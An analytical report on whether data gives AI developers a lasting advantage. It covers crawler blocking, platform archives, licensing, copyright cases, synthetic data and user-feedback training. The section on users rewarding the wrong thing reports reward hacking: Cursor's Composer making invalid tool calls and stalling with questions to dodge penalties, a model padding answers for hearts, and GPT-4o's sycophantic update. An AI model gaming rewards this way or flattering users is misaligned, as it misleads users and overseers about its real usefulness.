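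The market eventually tips to one firm for almost any initial difference in quality. The range of starting gaps at which both firms keep some users in every period shrinks as the contest gets longer. If α is 0.5 and γ is 1, values chosen here only for illustration, the paper's formula implies that at most about 1.2% of possible starting gaps leave the market shared after 40 periods. Once the market has tipped, the weaker firm stops trying to innovate because the leader could match any improvement at lower cost. The leader then has little reason to innovate either, and its data mainly keeps others out.

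Prüfer and Schottmüller also explain why this kind of advantage may outlast technical skill. A manufacturer can get much of what a rival has learned by hiring its engineers, but a firm that hires a rival's software developers still doesn't have the rival's user records. Luke Sernau's point about departing researchers therefore applies to methods, not to user data.

The two models need different assumptions:

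| | Hagiu and Wright | Prüfer and Schottmüller |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors | Two firms | Two firms |
| Effect of user data | Makes the product more valuable | Makes improvements cheaper |
| Ownership of data | Each firm keeps its own | Each firm keeps its own |
| Data that counts | From all past customers | From the previous period's users |
| Prices | Firms can sell below cost to win customers | Firms compete on quality alone |
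| Limit on improvement | A ceiling for each firm, in the main version | None |
| Result | An entrant with less data can win if it learns enough | The market almost always tips to one firm |

Whether improvement has a limit matters most. Prüfer and Schottmüller note that if quality had an upper bound, a smaller firm that kept some users could catch up as the leader approached it. Frontier models may have no such limit overall, but there may well be a limit to how much user data can improve them. The firms in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model also have no other source of equivalent data. When they have to share user data, the mechanism that tips the market disappears. Vendors who sell the same training tasks to every developer could have much the same effect without a law that requires sharing, which is why Morningstar's caveat about them is important.

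### How strong the loop would have to be

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. All the numbers in it are illustrative, not measurements of any real model. Suppose a model's error rate falls as a power of the amount of useful data:

error = A × data^(−b)

Here A is a constant and b measures how quickly the error rate falls as data grows. If b is 0.1, a developer with ten times as much data has an error rate about 21% lower, because 10^(−0.1) is about 0.79. Halving the error rate would take about 1,000 times as much data. If b is 0.3, ten times as much data is enough to cut the error rate by about half.

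Now let users respond to quality. Suppose that 1% more users raises quality by 0.1%, and that 1% more quality raises the number of users by 4%. One trip round the loop turns a 1% lead in users into a further 0.4%, so the loop has a strength of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The next trip adds 0.16%, then 0.064%, and the total approaches

1/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7

times the initial lead. A developer that would have had 10% more users than its rival because of a better-known brand ends up with about 17% more. At a strength of 0.9, the same 10% would become 100%. Only at a strength of 1 or more does the lead run away, with each trip adding at least as much as the one before.

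If quality is the inverse of the error rate and data grows in proportion to users, then 1% more users raises quality by about b%. If users respond to quality as before, a b of 0.1 gives the modest loop, with a strength of 0.4, while a b of 0.3 gives a strength of 1.2 and a runaway lead, which happens whenever b is above 0.25. People who agree that a data feedback loop exists can therefore expect very different markets if they disagree about the exponent b. How strongly users respond to quality matters just as much, and they may respond weakly if Evans is right that most people don't notice the differences between models.

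A loop with a strength below 1 cannot sustain a lead by itself. The multiplier of 1.7 holds only while something else, such as a brand or better engineering, keeps producing the original 10% lead. If that cause disappears, a 10% lead falls to 4% after one trip through the loop and 1.6% after the next, although a stock of still-useful older data would slow the decline. Most of Morningstar's case is consistent with this kind of loop, which strengthens a good developer's position but does not make it permanent.

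### What must be true of the data

The loop produces a lasting lead only if the data is useful, exclusive to the developer, legal to train on and slow to become outdated.

In June 2025, Asoni and colleagues found that data feedback loops were weaker in generative AI than in web search, because a conversation is much more complicated than a click and harder to use for automatic improvement. They added that the loops could become stronger as developers used more proprietary data to adapt their models. Coding tools are a plausible case, since a program either passes its tests or fails them. But for usage data to give large developers an advantage, it must also teach a model something it couldn't learn as cheaply from artificial tasks.

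Developers struggle to keep data exclusive. Will DePue, a former OpenAI engineer quoted by MBI Deep Dives, estimates that developers spend roughly $7 billion a year on outside data vendors. A company that builds an application on someone else's model can also collect its own usage records. Cursor, a popular coding tool, based one of its own models on an open-weight Chinese model. Elon Musk's xAI then acquired Cursor, and some investors expect its coding data to help xAI overtake Codex. A rival without users can therefore buy a company that has them, though only a rich rival can afford to.

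The legal condition conflicts with the first two. Records of finished professional work are probably among the most useful data and the hardest for rivals to obtain, but they often belong to businesses whose contracts forbid training on them. Consumers' conversations are easier to use lawfully, but every developer with a popular chatbot has many of them.

Data can lose its value because software changes, or because a new model no longer makes the mistakes that users corrected in the old one. A large archive then gives the leader little protection, and its advantage depends on its current users. That advantage can still tip a market in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, where only the previous period's users count, but a developer that loses its users soon loses the advantage too. The coding loop is too young to show whether the market will tip or the leader will lose its advantage. Claude Code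 became a great success only in December 2025, according to MBI Deep Dives, and by the following summer Codex was gaining ground and Meta had released a coding model.

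## Whether web-scale training data is open to every developer

Evans assumes that all developers can get roughly the same text, which would leave usage records as the main difference between their data. The assumption is right for older public web pages, since a newcomer can download more text than Thinking Machines used to pretrain Inkling. Newer pages are harder to get because many websites now block AI crawlers, and several developers own archives of posts, videos and code that their rivals are not allowed to use.

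### What anyone can download

Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, has copied pages from across the web since 2008 and provides the copies for free. These copies contain many repeats, menus and advertisements, so other groups publish cleaned versions. Similar open collections exist for code and books.

| Collection | Contents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, unfiltered | Web pages, with many repeats | 100–240 trillion |
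| RedPajama-Data-v2 | Filtered web pages | 30 trillion |
| FineWeb | Filtered web pages, mostly English | 15 trillion |
| The Stack v2 | Public computer code | About 0.9 trillion |
| Institutional Books | Nearly a million public-domain books from Harvard's library | 0.24 trillion |

*Model Maker Moats* (Berhane, 2026) gives the lower figure for unfiltered text, and the higher one is the size of the collection that Mohri and colleagues used for their projection. The two figures probably differ because the same page can appear in many of Common Crawl's snapshots. The book and code collections are tiny by comparison, though a model usually learns more per token from a textbook or a working program than from an average web page. A developer can add to these collections with its own crawler, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

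Public text is also finite. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition. On the trends of the time, developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if they heavily "overtrained" their models. Overtraining means training a small model on more text than is ideal for the training budget, so that the model is cheaper to run afterwards. Inkling's 45 trillion tokens would be 15% of this stock even if all of them were text.

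The limited supply of public text helps newcomers because a leader that has used all of it can't extend its lead by finding more. But it also means that private data and new ways of producing data account for more of any remaining difference between developers.

### How websites have closed to AI crawlers

A website can list the crawlers it doesn't want in a file called robots.txt, which works only if the crawlers' operators respect it. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) examined about 14,000 web domains that supply open training datasets. Within a year, site owners had fully restricted at least 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used dataset drawn from Common Crawl. Among C4's most important and actively maintained sources, the share was at least 28%. The restricted share of C4 was 45% when counting sites whose terms of service restrict crawling.

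Site owners have since gained a way to enforce their wishes. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles about 20% of web traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default and launched a scheme that lets sites charge crawlers for access. By December it had blocked 416 billion requests from AI bots, according to Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare*. A crawler can request the same page many times, so this figure doesn't measure how many pages developers lost.

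Publishers have a commercial reason to block these crawlers. A search engine copies a page and sends readers back to it, while an AI company may copy the page and send almost none. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* reports that Anthropic crawled 38,000 pages for every visitor it referred in July 2025, down from 286,000 in January.

When a site blocks crawlers, its pages remain in snapshots that were already taken. A company founded in 2027 will be able to get the web of 2020 about as well as OpenAI can, but it may struggle to get recent journalism, current software documentation and new discussions. It can make up for some of this with a search tool or a licence. A developer that crawled these sites before they blocked crawlers has its own copies and doesn't depend on what Common Crawl saved.

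### Google's search crawler

OpenAI and Anthropic use separate crawlers for training and search, so a site can refuse to supply training data and still appear in their search results. Google's main crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for search, AI training and grounding, in which a model receives relevant web pages while it answers a question. A site that blocks Googlebot loses its visitors from Google Search, which hardly any site can do without. Palmieri and Hufnagel report in *Google's AI advantage* that, among websites using Cloudflare's blocking tool, nearly seven times as many blocked crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot as blocked Googlebot and Microsoft's Bingbot.

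Cloudflare has twice published figures on how much of the web each crawler reaches. The October–November figures below come from Search Engine Journal. The later figures are approximate because they apply Palmieri and Hufnagel's ratios to their estimate that Googlebot reached roughly 8% of the sampled pages.

| Crawler | October–November 2025 | Two months to late January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Googlebot | 11.6% | 8% |
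| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 3.6% | 4.5% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Bingbot (Microsoft) | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | Not given | 0.01% |

Googlebot's lead over GPTBot fell from 3.2 times to under 1.8 times, and its lead over ClaudeBot fell from 4.8 times to 1.7 times. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, was still using the 3.2 figure on 30 January 2026, according to PPC Land, which also reported the newer figure. Either OpenAI and Anthropic narrowed the gap quickly or the measurement varies a lot between samples, and neither explanation fits well with Google having a fixed advantage.

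The counts also overstate what Google gains in training. They cover pages fetched, not pages used for training, and Google fetches many pages just to keep its search results up to date. Cloudflare sells tools for controlling crawlers and would benefit if Google had to split up Googlebot. Even if every extra page were as useful as the rest, 1.76 times as much data would lower a model's error rate by only 5–6%, assuming the error rate scales with the amount of data to the power of −0.1, the weaker of the two illustrative cases for the feedback loop.

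The gap is far wider for a developer that relies on Common Crawl. Googlebot reached 714 times as many distinct pages as CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. This matters less for general knowledge, because Common Crawl also has older snapshots, but those can't supply pages written last month. A newcomer that needs fresh text has to run its own crawler and persuade sites to allow it.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone furthest in dealing with Google's position. Its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), imposed on 3 June, obliges Google to let publishers withhold their pages from AI training and grounding without losing their place in ordinary search results. Google objected that the rules could restrict it more heavily than its closest AI rivals, but the CMA expects the rules to create a more level playing field.

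Under the requirement, Google doesn't have to remove material that its models have already learned from, and it may still use opted-out pages that appear in open datasets, which the CMA describes as "available to anyone to use". The CMA also rejected separate crawlers, Cloudflare's preferred remedy, as more costly than better controls. It doesn't expect withdrawn pages to significantly harm the quality of Google's models, because Google has a large existing index and can pay for content. A newcomer has neither advantage, so this reasoning supports the view that collecting data early gives a company some protection when access narrows later.

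If publishers use it, an opt-out can reduce the data Google gets, but it doesn't give other developers any more. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* that Google made its opt-out available worldwide in June 2026, and that the European Commission spent the summer asking publishers whether they would use it. Publishers who leave Google's AI answers may lose their place in the part of the results page that people see first. Rijo (2026) reports in *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* that Turkey's competition authority ordered Google in October to let news sites leave the AI answers but stay in search.

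### Archives that only their owners may use

The argument that training data is not open to every developer is stronger for platform data than for data crawled from the web. Google, Meta and xAI can draw on their own platforms, and Microsoft owns LinkedIn and GitHub, which is one of the largest stores of computer code. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, reports that most such companies changed their terms of service, without explicit notice, to let themselves train on users' material. Meta has used billions of Facebook posts and images, in over 100 languages, for its models.

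YouTube is the clearest case because Google sets the terms for both uploaders and rivals. SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* explains that people can upload videos only if they let Google train on them without payment. YouTube's policies bar other developers from training on the same videos. The Commission has been investigating since December 2025 whether these terms, and Google's use of publishers' pages, break EU competition law. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, five French publishing groups added a complaint in October 2026, and the investigation could end in fines of up to 10% of Google's global annual revenue.

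Radsch notes that people upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. The threshold for the top band in the EU's training summaries is a million hours, which YouTube receives in about a day and a half at that rate. No rival could commission video on this scale, so the archive could be a large advantage for models that learn from video.

YouTube is less impressive as a source of text. If every video contained non-stop speech at 150 words a minute, a year of uploads would yield about 3 trillion tokens of transcript. Many videos are music, games or near copies of one another, so the useful amount is much smaller. YouTube's ban also has not kept speech from its videos entirely out of rival models. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to help train GPT-4.

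Records of user behaviour are better protected than posts or videos. A rival can scrape a public video, but it can't see how long each viewer watched or what they searched for next, because this information never appears on a web page. Such records are valuable for recommending videos and selling advertisements, but their value for training a general-purpose language model is much less certain.

Radsch argues that a large company's power comes mainly from a combination of advantages rather than from any single archive. The company can combine its own data with licensed, scraped and synthetic data, set the terms on which others get access, and collect new data whenever people use its products. Google, for instance, can use YouTube material to improve a model, put the model into its search engine, and learn from how people respond. A rival might be able to match any one of these steps but not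 the whole sequence.

This describes well how an advantage could build up across several markets. It doesn't measure how much the advantage improves a model, and Google and Meta have not always led despite having these archives. Abbott replies that "data" covers so many different things that a large stock of one kind doesn't decide who has the advantage. A billion social media posts may be of little use for legal research or chip design, where a smaller specialised collection would help more.

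US officials lean towards Abbott's view. In August 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and saw greater risks in chips, power and construction (Casper, 2026, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*). But lawyers at Proskauer wrote in April that the FTC still counts proprietary training data among the inputs it watches, and that exclusive data partnerships may attract more scrutiny. European authorities have acted mainly against Google over its position in search, and one EU order requires it to share search data with rivals, including AI chatbots.

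### What licences cost

Developers can buy some of the material they can't freely collect. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the Journal's publisher, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay The New York Times $20–25 million a year, according to the Journal. Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year, according to press reports, and Radsch gives the same figure for Reddit's deal with OpenAI.

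Reddit sold its data to two rivals, and selling to more than one developer seems to be normal. Radsch reviewed public information about deals between content owners and AI developers, found exclusivity "extraordinarily rare", and concludes that licensed data is unlikely to be decisive while this remains true. Abbott and Marar (2026), in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, go further and argue that thriving data markets mean access to data is not currently a barrier to entry.

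A deal can favour one buyer without being formally exclusive. Some licences come with cloud computing credits or free AI tools, which only a company that sells those things can offer. The publisher may then find it costly to switch providers. Reddit also blocked other search engines after its deal with Google, so for a time only Google's search results could include new Reddit discussions.

A licence is a fixed cost, like the training run itself. Ten licences at $60 million each would cost $600 million a year, or 30% of what Thinking Machines raised in 2025. A newcomer of that size can afford a few sources but not everything its larger rivals buy.

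### What the courts have decided about books and news

US copyright law allows some copying without permission under a rule called fair use. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that it was fair use for Anthropic to train Claude on books and to buy printed books and scan them. But he found that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from millions of pirated copies. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

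Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors who sued had not shown that its model harmed the market for their books. He added that authors with better evidence might often win. Both decisions came from trial courts and don't bind other judges. They also don't settle the claims of news publishers such as The New York Times, which sued OpenAI in 2023. These publishers object both to training on their articles and to answers that replace a visit to their sites.

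Lawful collection looks cheap next to the settlement. At an assumed $30 to buy and scan each used book, 500,000 books would cost $15 million, a hundredth of what Anthropic paid. A company that starts now can use this method, which Alsup approved, and avoid the larger bill that Anthropic paid as an early collector.

But Anthropic could absorb the cost. It had announced $13 billion in new investment only days before the settlement, while the same payment would have used up three quarters of Thinking Machines' $2 billion. A lawsuit alone can close a smaller company. In 2020, the publisher Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a startup building an AI tool for legal research. Ross shut down early the next year and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. A judge didn't rule on whether its copying was fair use until four years after it closed.

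Radsch argues that legal uncertainty favours the largest companies. They collected huge amounts of text while the rules were unclear, and can now sign licences and present themselves as responsible buyers. Microsoft and Google also promise to cover some copyright claims against business customers who use their AI products, which a startup would struggle to match. Abbott opposes Radsch's wider case but warns that regulation also favours large companies, because they can afford licences, audits and lawyers more easily than startups.

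Abbott and Radsch disagree about the remedy. Abbott argues that heavy rules on data would themselves become a barrier to entry, while Radsch argues that a few companies can control access because effective rules are lacking. In March 2026, Ferguson said that large content companies' demands for a share whenever others train on their data felt like "rent-seeking" (Vasant, 2026, *US FTC chair warns about 'rent-seeking' by large content companies*).

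These costs fall harder on entrants, but mostly on those with little money. They have not stopped well-funded entrants. Thinking Machines, for example, built a competitive, though not leading, model while websites were restricting access and copyright claims were growing.

### Why similar answers don't prove shared data

Different developers' models write alike, as might be expected if they train on much the same text. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) collected 26,000 real requests that had no single correct answer, such as requests for stories or ideas. In one test, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers compared time to either a river or a weaver, most of them to a river.

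The researchers also measured how similar in meaning the answers to each request were, with identical answers scoring 100%. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%. The pattern held across companies and countries. The researchers suggested that the models might share training data or have been trained on other models' outputs, but they could not confirm either because developers keep their training data secret.

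Shared training data is a natural explanation for why different developers' models compare time to a river, but different data could produce the same metaphor. Writers have used it for more than two thousand years. If two developers split a large library at random and each trained a model on one half, both halves would contain the metaphor many times, and both models would probably choose it. Any two large samples of English have the same common phrases, facts and stories.

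Later training can also make models more alike. Human judges tend to prefer clear, familiar answers, so two companies that train on separate sets of judgements may reward the same style. Some vendors also sell data to several developers. If one company trains on text that another company's model wrote, its model can reproduce patterns from the other model without being trained on the original sources.

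Two models can write similarly, even offering the same metaphor, and still differ widely on Humanity's Last Exam, where a private collection of scientific material might help. A better test would be to question models about information that exists only in one company's archive, or to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes that archive. Outsiders can't run the second test on YouTube or Facebook data, and the owners have little reason to publish the results.

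### What synthetic data changes

A language model can produce or improve training data by rewriting a badly written web page as a clear explanation, discarding poor pages that a simpler filter would keep, or writing worked solutions to problems. Berhane expects models to produce a growing share of pretraining text this way. Synthetic data can therefore extend a limited stock of public text and may reduce the need for some licences.

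Abbott sees synthetic data as one of several reasons why no company can keep a lead through data alone. Radsch thinks it is more likely to reinforce existing advantages, because good synthetic data requires a good model, and good models have so far required large amounts of real data. On this view, a newcomer can't substitute synthetic data for the archives of YouTube or Facebook, since it would first need a model that had already learned what they contain.

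The newcomer doesn't have to build that first model. Other companies' open-weight models wrote Inkling's example answers, so Inkling could have picked up some of what those models had learned from real data, including data that Thinking Machines may never have had. But a borrowed model can't supply facts it never learned, and it can also pass on its mistakes.

Radsch's objection is also weaker where a computer can check the answer, and Radsch explicitly excludes simulations and synthetic mathematics from it. A model can attempt a mathematical problem a thousand times, and a program can keep only the correct solutions. The resulting data can be better than the model's average answer, and producing it doesn't require a private archive. Business plans and short stories have no equally reliable check, so human examples and judgements remain more valuable for them.

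The leading developers still have an advantage, but it comes more from the models they have built than from the data they have collected. Anthropic lists unreleased models among the sources of Claude Opus 5's synthetic data, and Berhane points out that a model can filter and write training data for its owner even if it is never sold. A newcomer has to use weaker open models, or pay for access to stronger ones whose terms usually forbid using their answers to build a competitor. It also needs enough computing power to generate and check trillions of tokens.

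## How much data from users improves a model

A newcomer can download web text and generate synthetic data with someone else's model, but it can't see how users respond to its rivals' answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company uses such responses in post-training. Its reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it.

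### From a conversation to a training signal

| What the user does | What it suggests | How it can enter post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a thumbs-up or a heart | The answer pleased the user | Trains a reward model, which then rates new answers |
| Asks again with a correction | The answer fell short in a particular way | Guides a better answer, which the model learns to imitate or prefer |
| Accepts or ignores suggested code | The suggestion was or wasn't worth showing | Serves directly as a reward |
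| Keeps, edits or deletes the code later | The code was or wasn't useful | Serves directly as a reward |
| Runs tests on the finished work | The solution works or fails | Serves as a reward, or supplies a new practice task |

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues classified messages from WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Users retried a request and gave the model some feedback in about 26.5% of their messages, and gave praise in only 1.25%.

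Jin and colleagues trained on retries by giving a model its earlier answer and the user's complaint, then having it write a new answer. Training then made the new answer more likely relative to the old one. Some complaints led to worse answers, so they discarded any new answer that a reward model scored below the original.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to skip the rewriting. They calculate how the probability of each token in an answer would have changed if the model had seen the user's next message in advance:

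A = log [p(token | conversation, next message) / p(token | conversation)]

Training makes a token more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or no, but the model answers in a full sentence and the user complains. Suppose the complaint would have lowered the probability of the first unwanted word from 0.8 to 0.2. A is then the natural logarithm of 0.2/0.8, or about −1.4, so the model learns to stop sooner without anyone having to label the conversation.

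Hearts and thumbs-up are easier to interpret but much rarer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's assistant put a heart on about 0.1% of its answers. The paper's reward model learned to predict hearts from a million examples, 10% of which had one. At the normal rate, collecting those 100,000 hearts takes about 100 million answers, or about a month for a chatbot with a million daily users who each send three messages a day. A company without users can't collect this much feedback, but a chatbot far smaller than ChatGPT could.

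### Gains from public conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained small open-weight models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares the tested model's answers with those of a reference model. Its score on MMLU-Pro, the test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 62.5% to 63.3%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on a set of hard prompts. These gains are modest, though 14,000 conversations is very little data. The conversations were with OpenAI's models, so Alibaba's models improved by learning from another company's users.

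Jin and colleagues also raised a model's average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8% using simulated user messages, so a developer could get this improvement without any users. They simulated the messages because they had no public record of real users working through hard problems. They took 10,000 wrong solutions to math problems, in which human annotators had marked the mistakes, and generated messages that pointed to the faulty step without correcting it.

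*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether training on a stronger model's answers works better when that model has seen the user's complaint. The study used GPT-4o-mini to write new answers to WildChat requests, with or without the complaint, and trained two older models on the results. The trained models were tested on MT-Bench, which has short questions written by researchers, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both.

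| Training data | Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | Vicuna-7B, WildBench | Mistral-7B, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, with the complaint taken into account | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

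Taking complaints into account helped both models on the short questions but hurt both on the harder WildBench requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely. Both models did best on WildBench when they were simply trained on the stronger model's answers to random requests.

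### What the Chatbot Arena experiment found

Chatbot Arena is a website where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It can supply preference data even to a developer that has no chatbot of its own, but it has not supplied all developers equally. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. (Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.)

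The Arena showed some companies' models much more often than those of others. On their busiest days, a model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, compared with 3.3% for one from the small developer Reka. A company that ran its own model for the Arena also saw every prompt sent to that model. If an outside firm ran the model, its developer often had to rely on public data or request 20% of the data from comparisons involving the model.

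Singh and colleagues then trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, changing only the share of Arena data in the training mixture. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For ArenaHard, GPT-4o judged the copies' answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
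|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The gains did not carry over to MMLU, where both models trained on Arena data scored slightly below the one trained without it. This may be partly because Arena prompts repeat. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month, so a developer with recent data has already seen some of the next month's prompts. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test and doesn't measure clearer explanations or a better tone, so the models may still have become more pleasant to use outside the Arena.

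This experiment gives a rough value for b, the exponent that determined the strength of the feedback loop in the earlier calculation. Increasing the Arena share from 30% to 70% supplied 2.3 times as much preference data and reduced the share of comparisons not won from 57.3% to 50.1%. If comparisons not won count as errors, b is about 0.16, but the loop in that example ran away only above 0.25. The estimate comes from two small models, and Arena data replaced other training data instead of adding to it. The test also closely resembled the training data, so the value for general ability is probably lower.

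### Cursor's training on live users

Cursor, the coding company, has published some of the most detailed results from a commercial product. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained in 2025 how they used these decisions as rewards. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

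0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to show nothing when a suggestion is less likely than that to be accepted.

The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, because each update changes what the model suggests. Cursor therefore repeatedly released a new version, collected responses and trained again, with each cycle taking 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so for the same number of requests they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main improvement was fewer unwanted interruptions, which makes the product better but doesn't show that the model became much better at writing code.

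Cursor later applied the same idea to Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reported that Cursor could release an improved version as often as every five hours. Each cycle used billions of tokens from user interactions. In a test comparing versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the programmer's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%.

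These gains are small for such a large amount of data, although they could add up if they are frequent. The researchers say the reward is noisy and that they need large batches of data to see progress, which favours a company with many users. They add that artificial tasks can't completely replace live use because simulating a programmer is much harder than simulating the programmer's computer.

Even so, Cursor credited the next big improvement, Composer 2.5, to more training, more complex reinforcement learning environments and new learning methods. Cursor built Composer 2.5 from the open-weight model Kimi K2.5.

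Cursor and SpaceXAI, the Elon Musk company formerly called xAI, trained Grok 4.5 partly on trillions of tokens of data from Cursor's users. When the model came out in July 2026, SpaceXAI said it beat some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models but not their largest and latest ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A huge collection of coding data was not enough to produce the best model. The data may still have improved Grok, but measuring by how much would require comparing it with a version trained without that data.

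SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August (Moon, 2026). The price also covered Cursor's staff, product and customers, so it doesn't show how much the data alone was worth. Cursor (2026) said the deal would give it the computing power to build stronger models, so it still needed a partner with more computing power even though it already had users and their data.

### When users reward the wrong thing

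A model can learn to collect rewards without becoming more useful. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as one that reads files. Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues fixed both problems by changing how they assigned rewards.

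Code completion has a similar problem. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimised its Copilot assistant for the highest acceptance rate, which can favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how much accepted code programmers keep. This measure is harder to game, but it takes longer to collect and requires access to the user's later work.

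Han and colleagues found the same kind of failure when they trained models on predicted hearts. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, giving hearts a small weight in training raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. But the models' scores for helpfulness and safety fell. With too much weight on hearts, a model could learn to end its answers with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The 28% gain is therefore a poor measure of how much the model improved.

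OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, after a failure of this kind. The update, which OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025, used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional reward. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. The ratings may not have been the only cause, because the update also included changes involving memory and newer data. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that the ratings had probably made the problem worse.

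OpenAI's automated tests had looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user results. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. More ratings of the same kind would not have solved this, because the problem was what they measured. OpenAI had plenty of ratings from its large user base, but it needed other tests to notice that the model had become worse.

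Natural feedback can also penalize a model for behaving correctly. *WildReward* (2026) reports that users sometimes respond negatively when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request, so it adds a step to check refusals. Liu and colleagues found that some Chatbot Arena users praised models for helping with harmful tasks. Developers need good judges to filter out such cases, but rivals can hire or build those judges too.

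### How much of this data stays exclusive

Business contracts restrict training on what customers write, but Dinneen and Vagle point out that these contracts may still allow a developer to use the data to improve routing (choosing which model answers a request) or to train separate classifiers that detect certain kinds of content. These uses could improve a service without changing the main model's parameters. The developer can also usually change the contract terms on its own.

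Consumer data is less restricted. Some users opt out of having their data used for training, which Kothari ignores in writing that every interaction feeds into future models unless the user has an enterprise agreement. Google's policy has been similar to OpenAI's and Anthropic's, with a setting called Keep Activity that controls whether it can use conversations in the Gemini app to improve its models, so none of the three has a clear legal advantage over the others. They differ more from a company with no consumer product than from one another.

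Outside vendors can narrow even that difference. They hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write or judge answers, and they build reinforcement learning environments that imitate office software or coding projects. This material is a good substitute for user data on whether a task succeeded, because a test can check that without a real customer, but a weaker one for data on what millions of people want when their requests are vague.

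A vendor that works for many developers also has a commercial reason to stay independent, because customers may leave if a rival buys a stake in it. Meta agreed in June 2025 to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a large data vendor. Reuters then reported that Google, Scale's biggest customer, planned to leave, and OpenAI also wound down its work with the company.

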